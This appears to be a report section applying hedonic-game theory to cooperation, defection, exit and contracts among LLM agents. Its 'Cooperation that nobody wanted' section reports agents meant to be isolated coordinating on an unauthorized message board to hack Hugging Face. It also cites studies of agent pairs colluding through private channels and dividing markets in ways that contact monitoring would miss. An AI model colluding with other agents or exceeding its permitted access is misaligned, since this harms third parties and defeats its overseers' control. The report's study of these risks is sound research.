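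Some of the best evidence that stable coalitions promote cooperation comes from comparing fixed and shuffled partners, but the effect doesn't hold for every model. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people's cooperation rate fell from 56.1% to 28.5% when their partners changed, while most of the models cooperated as much or more with changing partners. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions, and a Phi model's rate rose from 28% to 50%. A stable coalition doesn't make an agent more cooperative if the agent ignores whether it will meet its partner again.

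The partners in these experiments also could not choose whether to stay together. In a hedonic game, agents can leave a coalition, which gives them another way to punish a defector but also lets the defector move to a different coalition.

### Freedom to leave

The prisoner's dilemma shows how these two effects compete. Suppose Alice and Bob play repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. If both always cooperate, each gets 3 per round. If Bob defects once, he gets 5, Alice leaves for good, and Bob gets some amount $v$ in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good for Bob if

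$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge \frac{2}{5-v}$$

If Bob would be alone after Alice leaves, then $v$ is 0 and a 40% chance of another round is enough to keep him cooperating. If he could immediately find a new partner who cooperates with him, $v$ would be 3 and no chance below 100% would be enough. With an 80% chance, as in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, Alice's threat to leave keeps Bob cooperating only if he expects at most 2.5 per round elsewhere.

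Alice's freedom to leave therefore supports cooperation, but Bob's freedom to join someone else undermines it. One way to limit Bob's freedom while keeping Alice's is to let other agents know what Bob did and refuse to partner with him.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a reputation system for twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used in this report. Prompts made some of them prosocial and others self-interested. After each encounter, each agent updated its opinion of its partner, decided whether to gossip about that partner, and kept or cut the tie.

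With this system, agents cooperated 93% of the time by the end, and the remaining defectors became isolated. Without it, the rate was 9%, even though agents could still form ties. Removing gossip lowered the rate only to 90%, but when agents could gossip without recording reputations, the rate was 46%.

Ren and colleagues did not test reputations without also letting agents cut ties, so their results don't show how much cutting ties contributed. The reputation results from Tewolde and colleagues suggest that it may matter a lot. Their agents could see a partner's record but had to play with whomever they met, and they achieved at most 32% of the possible gain. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is rough.

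A partition that excludes defectors can't be Nash-stable, because an isolated defector gets 0 and would gain by joining the cooperators. It can only be individually stable, which allows the cooperators to veto the newcomer. Without the veto, the cooperators may keep leaving and the defector may keep following them, a pattern called run-and-chase. A designer who wants cooperation may therefore do better with a rule that lets teams refuse newcomers than with Nash stability.

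Choosing partners helps only if agents choose cooperative ones. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models in a game where agents could give up some of their own payoff to benefit their neighbours in a network, then drop or add connections. Groups of eight Mistral agents always cooperated, while groups of Phi3 agents cooperated only 32% to 43% of the time, even though they could also drop defectors. Agents could change their connections in every version of the experiment, so it can't show whether this freedom raised or lowered cooperation.

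Agents may also look for other qualities in a partner. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) gave an agent a choice of partners with equal capabilities but different personalities. It found that agents almost never chose agreeable partners, although agreeableness is among the personality traits that best predict how well human teams perform.

### When agents actually leave

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, directly studied whether agents choose to leave their group. Agents running on one of 15 OpenAI models first spent ten rounds sharing points with members of their own and other groups. In one version, three groups of four had different levels of wealth, and every agent was then offered a free move to another group. On eight models no agent accepted, and on six others at most 10% did. Even agents in the poorest group rarely moved. They usually explained that their group members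 had treated them well.

Most agents changed groups after their own group mistreated them. In another version, two members of an agent's group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along with it. On 14 of the 15 models, between 92% and 100% of these agents then gave up 3 of their 10 points to change groups. Without mistreatment, no agents on 13 of the models gave up points to leave.

This suggests that many current models would carry out the threat that supports cooperation in the calculation above. It also shows that when agents can't leave, cooperation can fall sharply even though the group's membership stays the same. For 13 models, mistreated agents that were still in their group kept 8 or 9 of every 10 points for themselves instead of sharing them.

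There are also remedies besides leaving. After the mistreatment, Chen had the offenders apologize or return the points, or had the rest of the group publicly reprimand them. All three helped, but on 14 models the reprimand did the most to restore agents' attachment to the group. On the stronger models, victims still gave the offenders almost nothing.

A group can also lose members that have no complaint about it. An invitation from the richest other group attracted every agent running on GPT-4o mini and 93% of those on GPT-4o, but at most 3% of those on several newer models, including GPT-5.4. So with the weaker models, whether a partition is stable may depend on whether another group invites the agents to move.

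### Failures in working teams

In many practical systems, the developer assigns agents to roles they can't leave, but these teams still fail. Cemri and colleagues (2025) produced a widely used classification of the reasons. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 records of runs on seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. It has 14 kinds of failure in three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

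Many of these failures don't involve free-riding. One agent can pass on an error in good faith, and the next can build on it. Agents with identical goals can therefore fail to cooperate effectively, and neither the prisoner's dilemma nor a hedonic game represents this kind of failure.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' prediction that better base models won't be enough to eliminate these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly organized group. Models have improved greatly since then, and the classification doesn't show how often current systems fail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in multi-round discussions that ended with a wrong answer, so it can't show how common the same problems are in discussions that succeed.

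### Cooperation that nobody wanted

Groups of AI agents sometimes cooperate more than their developers intend. In 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated from each other hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated on an unauthorized message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 700. Together they pursued goals that none could have achieved alone.

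In partition terms, OpenAI wanted each agent to be in a coalition of one, but the agents formed a much larger one. A designer in this position wants the large coalition to be unstable. The hedonic model is little help here because it includes only the members' own payoffs. If two agents gain 3 each by working together and reduce everyone else's payoff by 100, their coalition is still Nash-stable with a margin of 3.

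*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents form such coalitions when they have the chance. Groups of agents worked on shared tasks, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and two agents in each group got a private channel. The researchers measured whether this pair did better relative to the other agents than it did without the channel.

With prompts to maximize the pair's own joint reward, its advantage rose on 15 of 19 models. With ordinary cooperative prompts, it rose on 11. The second result is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. If the channel had no effect and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall on each model, it would rise on at least 11 of 19 about a third of the time. The channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, which could help it without any intent to collude.

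Agents' messages didn't reliably predict their actions. Some agents planned to collude but then often chose actions that didn't harm the group. In other cases, a pair gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than those with only department agents.

Agents can collude without forming a visible coalition. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) describes language-model agents that divided a market between them without communicating. A platform that monitored only which agents were in contact would miss this collusion.

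### Why staying doesn't reveal a preference

Observers of working systems can see which agents stay together, but Nash stability depends on what each agent would do if it could move. An agent's recorded behaviour can look the same whether the agent stays because it prefers its coalition, it is indifferent, its instructions assign it there, or it doesn't know it can leave.

Chen gives an example of how much the available options matter. When there were only two groups and one attacked the other, almost no agents in the attacked group said they would leave, since they would have had to join the attackers. With a neutral third group available, agents running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra still said they would stay. Yet all of them left when they could pay to do so, which neither their long stay nor their stated intention would have predicted.

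The Hugging Face incident has the opposite limitation. The agents' use of a shared message board shows that they could coordinate, but not that each preferred the group to working alone or would have stayed if another group had been available. Nakamura and colleagues likewise say that they infer collusion from behaviour rather than intent. To test whether a partition is Nash-stable, a platform's operators have to offer agents real alternatives and see whether they accept.

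### Payments between agents

All of this assumes that agents can't compensate each other. If they can, some games that had no Nash-stable partition gain one. Suppose that being together is worth −1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and that being alone is worth 0 to each. Without payments, this is run-and-chase, where Alice leaves and Bob follows her. If Bob pays Alice 2 whenever they are together, Alice gets −1 + 2 = 1 and Bob gets 3 − 2 = 1. Neither wants to leave, so the partition with both of them together is Nash-stable.

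Any payment between 1 and 3 would work, but 2 has the advantage of making the values symmetric. The same method works for any additively separable game. If the agent that gains more from a pair always pays the other half the difference between their values, both end up with the average:

$$\frac{v_i(j) + v_j(i)}{2}$$

The values are then symmetric, so a Nash-stable partition exists, as in Hasan's scheme for federated learning. But the method requires the true values, and agents have a reason to misstate them. If Alice claimed that she valued being with Bob at −3 instead of −1, the payment to her would rise from 2 to 3. After the payment, she would gain 2 and Bob would gain nothing.

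Payments can solve the prisoner's dilemma inside a coalition only if they depend on what the agents do, because an agent paid just for belonging can still defect. In the earlier game, suppose an agent that defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 3. The defector then gets 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The cooperator gets 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 it would get by defecting too. Each agent now does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

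### Promises and enforceable contracts

Alice will stay in exchange for a promised payment only if she expects Bob to pay. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep such promises. Two copies of a model had to cross a board of coloured squares, and each held chips mostly of one colour. They could promise to cover some of each other's moves later, but nothing forced them to keep these promises.

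Agents failed to keep 32% of these promises on average across six models, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate varied from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. If Bob failed to pay Alice at the average rate, his promise of 2 would be worth 1.36 to her, which still covers her cost of 1. At Qwen's rate it would be worth 0.12, and she would leave.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate contracts that software enforced. With contracts about who would pay for which squares, the agents' joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with one written as code, and 46% with one written in ordinary language. Agents often cited an ordinary-language contract as a reason to refuse further trades, even when it didn't cover everything they needed.

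The contracts didn't always give both sides a reason to take part. On boards where only one agent needed help, the weaker agent's reward rose by 68%, while the stronger one's didn't change significantly. An agent that gains nothing from a partnership has no stability margin, so even a small change could make it leave. Agents could also negotiate direct transfers of points, but in 39% of cases on these boards, only one side received any.

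In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, agents proposed and voted on contracts that made payments depend on what agents did. These contracts worked better than any other arrangement in the experiments, but they don't guarantee cooperation, because it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) also reports that in some games with efficient outcomes, side payments produce only inefficient equilibria.

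Current models can therefore negotiate useful payments and commitments, at least in games where software holds the points and carries out the terms. Outside such games, a platform would need a reward that agents will act to obtain and a way to enforce its transfer. Payments and commitments would also strengthen coalitions that a designer wants to break up, since colluding agents could pay a reluctant member to stay.
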